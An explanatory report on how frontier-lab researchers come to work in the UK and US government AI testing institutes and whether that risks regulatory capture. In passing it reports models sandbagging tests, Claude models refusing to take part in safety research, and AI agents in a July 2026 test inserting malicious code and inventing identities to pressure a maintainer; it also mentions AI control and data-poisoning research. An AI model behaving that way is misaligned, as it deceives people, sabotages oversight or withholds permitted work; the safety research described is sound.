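# Frontier lab staff in government AI safety institutes: expertise and the risk of capture

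## The government testing institutes and how lab staff come to work in them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain founded one in November 2023, the United States has its own, and several other countries have followed. The models come from frontier labs, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose systems. People who know how to build and probe such models are scarce, and most of them work at those companies or did until recently, so the institutes have to recruit from the companies whose models they test. This raises concerns about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. How serious the concern is depends partly on whether a researcher has resigned from a lab or is on loan and expects to return.

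### What the institutes do

The UK institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Much of their work is evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, often before the company releases it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister divided up that department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*).

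The US centre is part of the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and had no permanent director in November 2026.

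Neither body licenses models, so a company needs no approval from either before a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. American labs also take part voluntarily. ABC News contrasts this with US car regulation, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. An AI institute can find and report a fault, but it cannot order the company to fix it. If company ties did bias its staff's judgement, the damage would be in the choice of tests and the wording of findings, since the institute grants no licences.

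### Being on loan and having left

A secondment is a temporary loan of a worker to another organisation, after which the worker is expected to return to the original employer. The terms vary, but Queen Mary University of London's *Secondment Policy* is typical. The worker remains a university employee on the same terms, keeps any pay progression due in the old post, and returns to that post at the end. The host and home organisations sign an agreement that divides the legal liabilities between them.

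Under those terms, a secondee from a frontier lab differs from an ordinary hire. The lab may keep paying the secondee's salary, or the government may reimburse it. The lab also holds the secondee's job open and decides on their next promotion. Someone who has resigned from a lab is paid by the government, relies on government managers for promotion and has no right to the old job, though resigning does not in itself prevent a return.

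Resignation and leave also differ in how they affect an employee's shares. Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, in instalments over several years. Employees who resign usually forfeit unvested shares, while those on leave may keep them. Vested shares belong to the employee either way, so a researcher who has resigned from a lab can still join government with a large financial stake in it.

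The UK institute's best-known recruits from the labs resigned before joining it. Its chief scientist, Irving, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job.

### The British route

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, exempt an appointment from that rule where the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten exceptions, including temporary appointments (Exception 1), secondments (Exception 3) and highly specialist skills (Exception 4). Departments can usually apply Exception 1 themselves, subject to later audit. They need the Commission's approval beforehand for any exception at Pay Band 2 of the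 senior civil service or above, and for a post of any grade whose salary reaches the Pay Band 2 minimum. Because of the salary test, the approval requirement covers well-paid engineers at the institute who manage nobody, as well as senior officials.

Case-by-case approval did not suit the market for AI researchers. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The department argued in its business case that the team had to be set up quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "class approvals", in which the Commission agrees to a set of exceptional appointments before anyone knows who will fill them. It fixes the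 type of role and the recruitment method, which for the institute included several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute then chooses the people and reports each appointment. The Commission began with a small number of posts, monitored how the institute used them, raised the department's allowance, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

So the institute hires without open competition but still assesses candidates closely. In a 2024 advertisement for a senior research scientist, the AI Safety Institute listed the contract as "Temporary (not fair and open)", for 12 to 24 months, and required a coding test, a take-home exercise and several interviews. Candidates who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules could still apply, and the institute said it might second them from their current employer or a third party, without excluding frontier labs.

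The best evidence of which arrangement the institute used is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025, which lists 33 appointments across government. Fifteen are at the institute, in posts ranging from head of testing and chief information security officer to software engineer. All 15 are 24-month temporary appointments, and none is a secondment.

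The other 18 entries are all secondments. Twelve are lawyers whom the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, borrowed from law firms for five to eight months. The rest are four academics at the Foreign Office, a school improvement adviser, and one person in a digital programme that the institute's parent department ran to bring in private-sector specialists. Borrowing from industry was thus an established practice in Whitehall, including in that department, while the institute was hiring on fixed terms.

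The table covers only one half-year, the higher pay levels, and two kinds of permission: class approvals and "bulk" approvals, which apply to a group of people already named. It omits anyone whose name the government withheld for confidentiality. Senior exceptions that the Commission approves one at a time go into separate monthly lists, such as the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) for October 2025, which includes an adviser on secondment to the Department for Education. The table also does not list previous employers, so it cannot show how many of the 15 came from a lab. However, the Commission counts a secondment as an exception even if the secondee won an open competition, so a lab employee seconded under the institute's class approval at this pay level should have appeared in the table.

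Less public data is available on staff below that level. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the department made 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August. Only one of the 16 was in a senior civil service grade. The department called the number typical and said that many of its recent appointments by exception were of technical staff to short-term posts at the institute. It also mentioned "significant numbers of secondees" across the department but did not give their home employers.

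Public interest in that summer's exceptions across the civil service led the Commission to review those that departments had approved themselves in July and August 2024. It was largely satisfied and found fewer exceptions than usual for such a period, but it asked departments to justify them more clearly in writing and to challenge them more rigorously internally. When it checked again in December 2025, about half of the organisations had carried out all of its recommendations and the rest only some.

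Someone on a two-year contract, like someone on loan, knows from the first day that the government post will end. The contract appointee has no guaranteed job to return to, but a frontier lab is an obvious next employer.

### Secondments on record in Britain

Secondees have worked on the government's AI testing from the start, though the known ones came from outside the labs. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that the two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways of governing new technology, would join on secondment to develop tests of models' social effects. The taskforce's research director kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. The taskforce said its researchers had gained experience at places including DeepMind and Microsoft, but it described them as recruits who had "chosen to come into public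 service".

The wider department borrowed staff from industry more freely. The *DSIT opportunities* page of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, advertised 25 places in 2025 for experts to work part-time in government for 12 months while keeping their jobs. The themes included AI regulation and adoption, deepfakes, semiconductors and quantum technology, but not the testing of frontier models. techUK told employers that their staff would come back with "new insights, connections, and strategic experience". Companies do gain these things from lending staff, and critics object to that.

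Three organisations with interests in AI policy also placed people in the department. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consulting firm, and the Ellison Institute of Technology had both sent senior staff, and that the British AI company Faculty had embedded one employee. The Blair institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them straight back to the same job. openDemocracy saw this as a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues.

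None of the three is a frontier lab, and the reported concern was about AI policymaking, not model testing. No public record found so far names anyone on loan from a frontier lab to the UK institute, but the published data has gaps, so this doesn't prove it has never happened. The records show that the institute could legally borrow lab staff and advertised a version of that option, but filled its senior technical posts another way in the one half-year with detailed figures.

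### The American routes

American law is stricter about who may lend. The main instrument for bringing outsiders into federal agencies on loan is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The regulation that implements it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), admits staff from state, local and tribal governments, from universities and from "other organizations". It defines that last phrase narrowly:

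- bodies that represent state or local governments
- associations of state or local public officials
- non-profits that offer research, advisory, educational or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management
- federally funded research and development centres

There is no category for a for-profit company, and a body applying as an "other organization" must submit proof of non-profit status from the tax authorities. A frontier lab organised as a business therefore cannot lend an engineer to the US centre this way.

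For those who qualify, the arrangement is a true secondment. An assignment lasts up to two years and may be extended for two more. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, says on its *Intergovernment Personnel Act* page that the host agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, and that the written agreement should protect the person's right to return to their old post or a comparable one. The assignment ends at once if the person loses their home job. People on assignment may lead projects but may not rate or discipline federal staff, and agencies should not use assignments as a path to permanent posts. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies throughout.

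An organisation that qualifies to lend staff to the government can still have company money behind it. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such case. Ben Buchanan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while Georgetown paid his salary and the government reimbursed the university each month. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of the center's funds, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that AI fellows on such loans might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

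In that case, the lab is connected to the official through an investor, a foundation and a university, and the Washington Examiner itself conceded that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's views. This connection is much weaker evidence of company influence than a lab employee working in government would be.

A newer programme, the US Tech Force, makes that second arrangement possible. The Trump administration announced it in December 2025 and planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year jobs, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). The government also wanted more than 100 managers from technology companies, who would take unpaid leave and remain company employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* counts roughly thirty partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI,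 Meta, Microsoft and Google's public-sector arm. Partners can nominate employees for the programme and agree to consider its alumni for jobs afterwards.

Their shares were the legal obstacle, because section 209 of title 18, a federal criminal statute, forbids officials to take outside pay for their government work. A manager on leave whose stock units kept vesting might appear to be taking such pay. OPM called the problem "existential" for the scheme, since nearly everyone it hoped to recruit would have such awards and few would give them up.

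The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion dated 3 March, resolved the matter in the recruits' favour. OPM had asked about a hypothetical employee of a large, publicly traded technology company. The company awarded the employee stock units in December 2024, before any discussion of government service, and they vest every quarter for three years as long as the person remains an employee. The legal test is whether there is an "intentional, direct link" between the outside pay and the government work. The department found none on these facts, because the employee had earned the units earlier and they would vest in the same way during any other kind of leave.

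That answer came with conditions. A company should make any discretionary stock grants before it begins choosing nominees, so that the grants cannot reward people for joining the government. It should not give people on government leave better benefits than people on comparable leave for other work. Most importantly, the Justice Department assumed, at OPM's request, that each recruit would stay out of every matter affecting the home company. It also relied on OPM's description of the jobs as discrete technical projects without a policymaking role. It declined to consider stock awards at start-ups, whose practices are less settled. OpenAI was not publicly traded at the time, so the hypothetical employer resembles Microsoft more closely than it does a frontier lab.

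Ethics lawyers doubted that the assumption about recusal would hold in practice. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. Michael Fallings, a lawyer in private practice, asked which employer a person working for two at once would be more loyal to. Their doubts concern federal technology work in general, and neither the opinion nor Nextgov/FCW mentions company managers going to the US centre. Recusal would be harder at a testing body, because an OpenAI manager there would have to stay away from every test of an OpenAI model, and perhaps from tests of rivals' models too, since a competitor's bad result can also move the value of OpenAI's shares.

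## What the institutes gain from people with lab experience

The argument for hiring from frontier labs has four premises: testing an advanced model well takes specialised knowledge, people acquire much of it by working at a lab, they can still use it in government, and the government could not get it as well from anyone else. Few people dispute that testing takes specialised knowledge, but the British experience gives much weaker support to the idea that only the labs can supply it.

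### Counting years of experience

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce in June 2023. The department that housed it had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce said its researchers had more than 50 years of collective experience after 11 weeks, and 150 years after 18 weeks, in its second progress report. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called this total the organisation's "core KPI" (main performance measure) and said it had reached 168 by January. That May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers instead of total years of experience.

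The figure is the total time team members had spent on frontier AI. It shows that the government went from almost no expertise to a working team within months, but it is a poor guide to what the team could do. None of the progress reports defines frontier experience. The early recruits came from non-profits and a university research centre as well as from companies, so a year outside a lab apparently counted the same as a year inside one. Five people with ten years each would also produce the same total as fifty people with one year each.

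The total also doesn't show turnover. It rose over the winter of 2023–24 even though David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, went back to his own work and Rumman Chowdhury, a research director from a non-profit, stepped back from her post. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 technical researchers the institute had by February 2024, they averaged about seven years each, mostly from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

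### Tasks that call for inside knowledge

A model's score in a test depends partly on the skill of the tester, who writes the prompts, chooses the tools the model may use and decides how long to let it try. A clumsy set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. Evaluators call the work of drawing out everything a model can do "elicitation". A researcher who has watched a lab's engineers get strong results from a model has some idea of what a good score looks like, and may notice when a low score is the result of a poor test.

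The AI Security Institute's cyber tests depend heavily on this skill. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In spring 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. When a model falls short in such a test, staff have to judge whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, says that staff experimented that year with ways to detect it.

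Governments also have to assess companies' arguments that their products are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published an example of one for safeguards against misuse. If a company argues that criminals would take too long to break its model's safeguards, the strength of that claim depends on how thoroughly the company tried to break them itself. Someone who has worked at a lab knows how thorough such attempts tend to be when a release date is close. Irving, who worked on safety cases at the institute, wrote that most people at the labs mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution.

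Inside knowledge should also help officials decide what to ask a company for. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in 2023 the UK government asked the labs for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable intellectual property. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

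The institute's request for weights may have been premature more than a sign that it lacked lab experience. Irving, who had plenty of that experience, later told TIME that the institute would ask for weights again if its research came to need them.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) is a better example of asking for the right thing. The researchers tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They needed a realistic picture of safety researchers' daily work at a lab, and they obtained a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They confirmed no case of sabotage across four models, though the Opus snapshot and another Claude model often refused to take part in the safety research. Former lab staff would help design such a test, but the institute's researchers could also have learned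 about lab work from the companies they collaborate with.

### Who came, and what they gave up

Three of the institute's senior recruits came from labs, where they had done quite different jobs. Irving had the deepest technical background in AI safety. Before working at OpenAI and DeepMind, he co-led a team at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove theorems. He is best known for "debate", a proposal to supervise very capable AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. He joined the institute as a research director and became its chief scientist. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving to found a non-profit research organisation in California, while staying on as an adviser.

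Jade Leung led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, including regulation and safety protocols for future models. Her expertise was therefore more in controlling advanced models than in training them. She joined the taskforce in October 2023, became the institute's chief technology officer the next year and later also advised the prime minister on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time roles at the end of September.

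Pawan Mudigonda, now a research director, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve algorithms. The AI Security Institute's website lists six leaders, and only Mudigonda's and Leung's biographies mention a job at a frontier lab.

People with lab experience take a large pay cut to join. In a September 2026 advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* offered salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. Nearly half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" added to a base of £74,605, and the employer contributes about £21,600 more to a pension. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that £145,000 is the ceiling for everyone except senior leaders, and that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

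The institute could not close this gap from its present budget of £66 million a year, since paying 100 technical staff $2 million each would cost more than twice that. The taskforce acknowledged in 2023 that it could not compete on pay and would have to "compete on mission". Recruiting on mission probably favours people who care strongly about AI risk and people who have already earned enough at a lab to afford the pay cut. Some staff told The New York Times that they saw the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they did not plan to stay. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors.

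### How much of the knowledge carries over

Irving's two essays give an unusual view of how a lab career shapes a researcher's judgement. In the first, he wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly and that governments could help companies coordinate. He had also felt uneasy at DeepMind because technical safety work in labs can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice.

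In his leaving essay, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he had thought joining government meant setting technical safety research aside, because the work he cared about fitted better in a company with frontier models and enormous computing power. He now calls this "a bad take" and attributes it to his "AI lab blinders". He still thinks some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he argues that people at labs easily come to see that research as the important part of the field, and that with "a dose of groupthink" their safety teams settle into a narrow range of strategies.

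This is one man's account, and it suits his plan to start an independent research organisation. But he is describing his own error, which makes the account more credible. It matters for recruitment because a new hire from a lab may bring the same assumptions along with technical skill. He also describes work on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, where lab experience offered little to copy. When the institute began this research, no developer had such defences, so its staff simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors.

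Former lab staff's knowledge of how models are trained also goes out of date. According to The New York Times, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models, but the institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies share selected details. Either way, former staff depend on their old employers to keep their knowledge current.

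The institutes also depend on the companies for models. Irving told TIME in 2025 that, given the institute's level of access, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could only be done at the labs. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the labs in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, during which its staff could not use their skills on those models.

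### Other places to find the expertise

University researchers have held senior posts at the institute since it was a taskforce. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined in 2024 to lead its work on AI's effects on society and is still a research director. In 2025, *Science* published the institute's study of how AI persuades people, which had more than 76,000 participants. Such studies require skill in running experiments on people, which a university can teach as well as any AI company.

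Academics are less likely to have trained a model at the largest scale, because industry has long had far more computing power. Many also keep their university jobs or return to them, as Krueger did after six months. Academics can also have ties to the labs. Summerfield, for example, began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

Non-profit evaluators have more direct testing experience. ARC Evals, now called METR, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests before the taskforce made it a partner in 2023. Such groups can also check the institute's own work. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a test on 28 July 2026 in which AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The AI Security Institute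 acknowledged that its own test design played some role and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

However, a non-profit has no government authority behind its requests, and it competes with the institute for the same researchers. Some of its expertise may come from the labs anyway. ARC Evals, for example, began at the Alignment Research Center, whose co-founder Paul Christiano had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team.

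Intelligence officers know how hostile states and criminals operate, and they can work with secrets that a company's testers may never see. This helps the institute judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and had led an AI research lab. But a career in intelligence gives little practice in building commercial frontier models. Career civil servants know how to get things done in Whitehall. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, came from the prime minister's private office.

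The government can also train its own specialists. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, looks for applicants with hands-on experience in language model research but does not require them to have worked at a lab. Xander Davies, 25, one of the team's two leaders, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. The New York Times reports that his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But training takes time and needs experienced researchers to teach. Two-year contracts also give the government little time to benefit from the training. A few senior recruits from labs may therefore be more useful as mentors than as testers.

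### Whose results are they?

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and The New York Times credits it with finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. No public evidence shows how much of this was due to former lab staff. The institute says that its technical staff include people from industry, universities and non-profits, but it does not publish the proportions or say who designed which test. Its large budget, ample computing power and early access to models could each explain much of its success.

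Some of the labs' expertise reached the institute without anyone changing jobs. For example, Anthropic worked with the institute on a large study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Even Davies's success is hard to interpret, because he leads a team at an institute that also employs alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, who could have helped.

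The senior lab recruits have contributed most clearly by helping to build the institute itself. The Cabinet Office credits Leung with a leading role in establishing it and with helping to build its technical research. Hogarth recalls a potential recruit in 2023 who doubted that the government would ever attract "someone like Geoffrey Irving". After Irving joined, Hogarth cited him, Leung and two Oxford academics to encourage other researchers to apply.

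## How ties to a lab could bend an institute's judgement

Regulatory capture is a matter of degree and can occur without bribery or a conscious decision to help a company. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms: identifying with the industry, sympathising with firms' difficulties in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. An AI tester could likewise admire a lab's safety team and still write a damning report about its model.

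A tester who went easy on a lab might stop an experiment early, leave a weak area untested or describe a serious failure as minor. Several kinds of ties could encourage this, and they affect people on loan from a lab differently from people who have resigned from one.

### Shares and the job held open

A tester who owns shares in a lab loses money if a bad result lowers the company's value. The conflict is usually larger for someone on loan from the lab, whose shares may keep vesting, than for a former employee of the same seniority. The size of the holding can matter more than whether the person has left the lab, since an early employee who resigned could own far more than a junior engineer on loan. Shares could also encourage a tester to be harsh on a rival lab, since the tester might gain from that lab's bad result.

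The risk that staff will stay loyal to a lab because they expect to return applies almost entirely to those on loan. Colleagues at the lab may know who worked on a report, and a secondee can think about going back to them even without a threat. Former employees have no manager to please at their old company, though they may still have friends there. Some leave on bad terms and might judge the company too harshly.

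### The price of a harsh report

Former lab employees on two-year contracts have to think about their next job. A researcher at the UK institute might earn £145,000, the top salary below senior leadership, and hope to join the lab whose model they are testing. The other figures in this example are invented. The lab would pay £600,000, which is £455,000 more. If a harsh report cuts the chance of getting that job from 50% to 40%, the researcher loses 10% of £455,000, or £45,500, in expected pay for each year in the job.

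Suppose the researcher also owns £1 million of the lab's shares, and the report lowers their value by 1%. The researcher would lose £10,000 once, whereas the expected loss of pay over three years in the job would be £136,500. On these figures, a rule that made the researcher sell the shares would remove only the smaller incentive.

The result depends heavily on the researcher's other options. The calculation assumes that without the lab job they would keep earning £145,000. If they could earn £300,000 outside the labs, the harsh report would cost them £30,000 a year.

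A better chance of a job at a rival lab could offset the whole loss. If the harsh report impresses a competitor that also pays £600,000, and raises by 10 percentage points the chance that the researcher moves there instead of staying in government, the gain equals the loss. If the chance rises by 15 points, the researcher comes out £22,750 a year ahead. For a rival that pays only £400,000, the chance would have to rise by about 18 points to offset the loss.

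Labs have some reason to reward rigour, because they employ people to find flaws in their own models. But there are only a few labs, and a researcher who has criticised all of them may wonder whether any will offer them a job.

The hope of a lab job influences former employees more than people on loan, who already have a job to return to. Rival offers also do less to protect the independence of people on loan, who would have to give up their old post and probably some unvested shares to accept one. The hope of a lab job can equally influence an academic or a new graduate who has never worked at a lab, so an institute that refused to hire former lab staff would still have the problem.

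### What happened at the patent office and the SEC

The clearest evidence that future jobs affect official decisions comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all the hiring firms were law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners' approval rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for applications filed by their future employers than for those filed by other firms. The average approval rate was 63%. The lower estimate adjusts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success rate.

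A firm might simply have sent better applications to an examiner it later hired, or the examiner might have liked its work. Several further results make these explanations less likely:

- The patent office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.
- Examiners were also lenient towards firms they might have joined. With full controls, they approved 5 points more applications from other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer.
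- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests lower quality.

The study is about officials who leave government for industry rather than those who arrive from it. The patent office recruits most examiners straight from university, so earlier jobs in industry cannot explain their leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that examiners and firms made explicit deals, and an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) explain that officials and firms could reach such an understanding by learning what to expect from past behaviour and industry norms. There would then be no explicit agreement for ordinary anti-corruption measures to expose.

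Securities lawyers showed nearly the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If those lawyers had been trying to please future employers, their cases should have had milder outcomes.

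Lawyers who left the SEC for firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher enforcers while at the agency. Moving from the middle of the scale of firm specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. One explanation is that these firms hire for expertise, which government lawyers can show by winning hard cases. However, enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

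The study looks only at what happens after the SEC files charges, so it would miss a lawyer who did a firm a favour by never bringing a case. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. The equivalent favour at an AI institute would be choosing not to run a test.

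A tester at an AI institute resembles both a patent examiner and a trial lawyer. Like the examiner, the tester directly judges the work of a possible employer. But the work is also difficult and partly public, so a rival lab can see who is good at it, as law firms can with trial lawyers. One reason to take the patent result seriously is that examiners faced a far smaller pay gap than the one between the UK institute and a frontier lab. Examiners with two years' service earned about $75,000 to $104,000, and patent attorneys started at up to $160,000.

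Firms may also benefit after an official joins them. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 1.9 million people in top corporate positions and found that one in three US public companies employed a former regulator. Companies more prone to cheating received fewer fines after hiring one. The former officials may have used their connections, or they may have taught the companies to follow the rules.

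### Shared assumptions and the Christiano appointments

People who have spent years at a lab may also bring its view of which risks matter, even if they have no financial interest in it. Irving described something like this when he remarked on his own "AI lab blinders". The effect is probably similar for secondees and former employees, though secondees stay closer to the lab's thinking and have less time to question it, and some former employees left because they disagreed with it.

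Daily contact with an industry can have the same effect on officials who never worked in it. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that SEC lawyers may come to share defence lawyers' hostility to shareholders' class actions, because they deal constantly with defence lawyers and rarely meet the lawyers who bring these cases. The same could happen to institute staff if they talk to lab researchers every week and seldom to people whom AI products have harmed.

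Studies of officials' earlier careers find a weaker effect than critics of such hiring might expect. Makkai and Braithwaite found that, among the nursing-home inspectors, former senior industry managers had less tough attitudes to enforcement. Inspectors who hoped for a future industry job tended to show the other two forms of capture, identification and sympathy. Neither attitudes nor career paths explained much about how toughly inspectors enforced the rules. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers.

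The best-known dispute about a former lab employee in the institutes was largely about assumptions. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the UK taskforce's advisory board in 2023. The Citizens, a campaign group, objected that the taskforce would work closely with OpenAI and that it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in the company. The group also pointed out that the taskforce had made his research centre a partner.

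The Citizens' broader complaint was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. The Citizens argued that talk of distant catastrophe helps large technology companies by drawing attention away from biased algorithms, disinformation and monopoly. On this view, a taskforce could serve the companies' interests by investigating the wrong dangers, however strictly it tested for them. The group raised similar objections to academics on the taskforce, noting, for instance, that Google had given several million dollars to Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

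The argument about catastrophe is open to doubt, because someone who believes a company's product could kill large numbers of people has a strong reason to test it severely and support restrictions on it. The campaign group showed that Christiano had connections to OpenAI and effective altruism but did not identify a decision that those connections had changed.

A similar argument followed in the United States in 2024, when the Commerce Department was considering him for its new institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited anonymous sources who said some NIST staff had threatened to resign, though anonymous accounts cannot show how widespread the unease was. The staff reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view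 that the distant future matters greatly, would damage the institute's objectivity. They also reportedly resented the process, in which the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was said to have made the choice directly.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment, telling VentureBeat that President Biden's executive order on AI had directed NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, lists among his qualifications his work at OpenAI and the model-testing project he had started, which became METR.

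Kaushik's reply answers the charge that Christiano was the wrong person for the work the president had ordered. But critics of the focus on catastrophe dispute whether the president should have ordered that work, which the reply doesn't settle.

### Knowledge that goes back to the lab

An institute's staff may see a company's unreleased model, learn where its safeguards fail and find out when it plans to launch. An OpenAI employee on loan who tested an Anthropic model would later take that knowledge back to a direct competitor. The risk is greater with loans than with former staff, who may never join a rival and whose information may be out of date if they do. This risk could also weaken the tests even if nobody leaked anything, because companies might share less with an institute where a competitor's employee worked.

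The secondee would also learn about the institute's methods. A lab that knew which dangerous abilities the government tests for, and how, could train its models to do well on those tests without making them safer in general.

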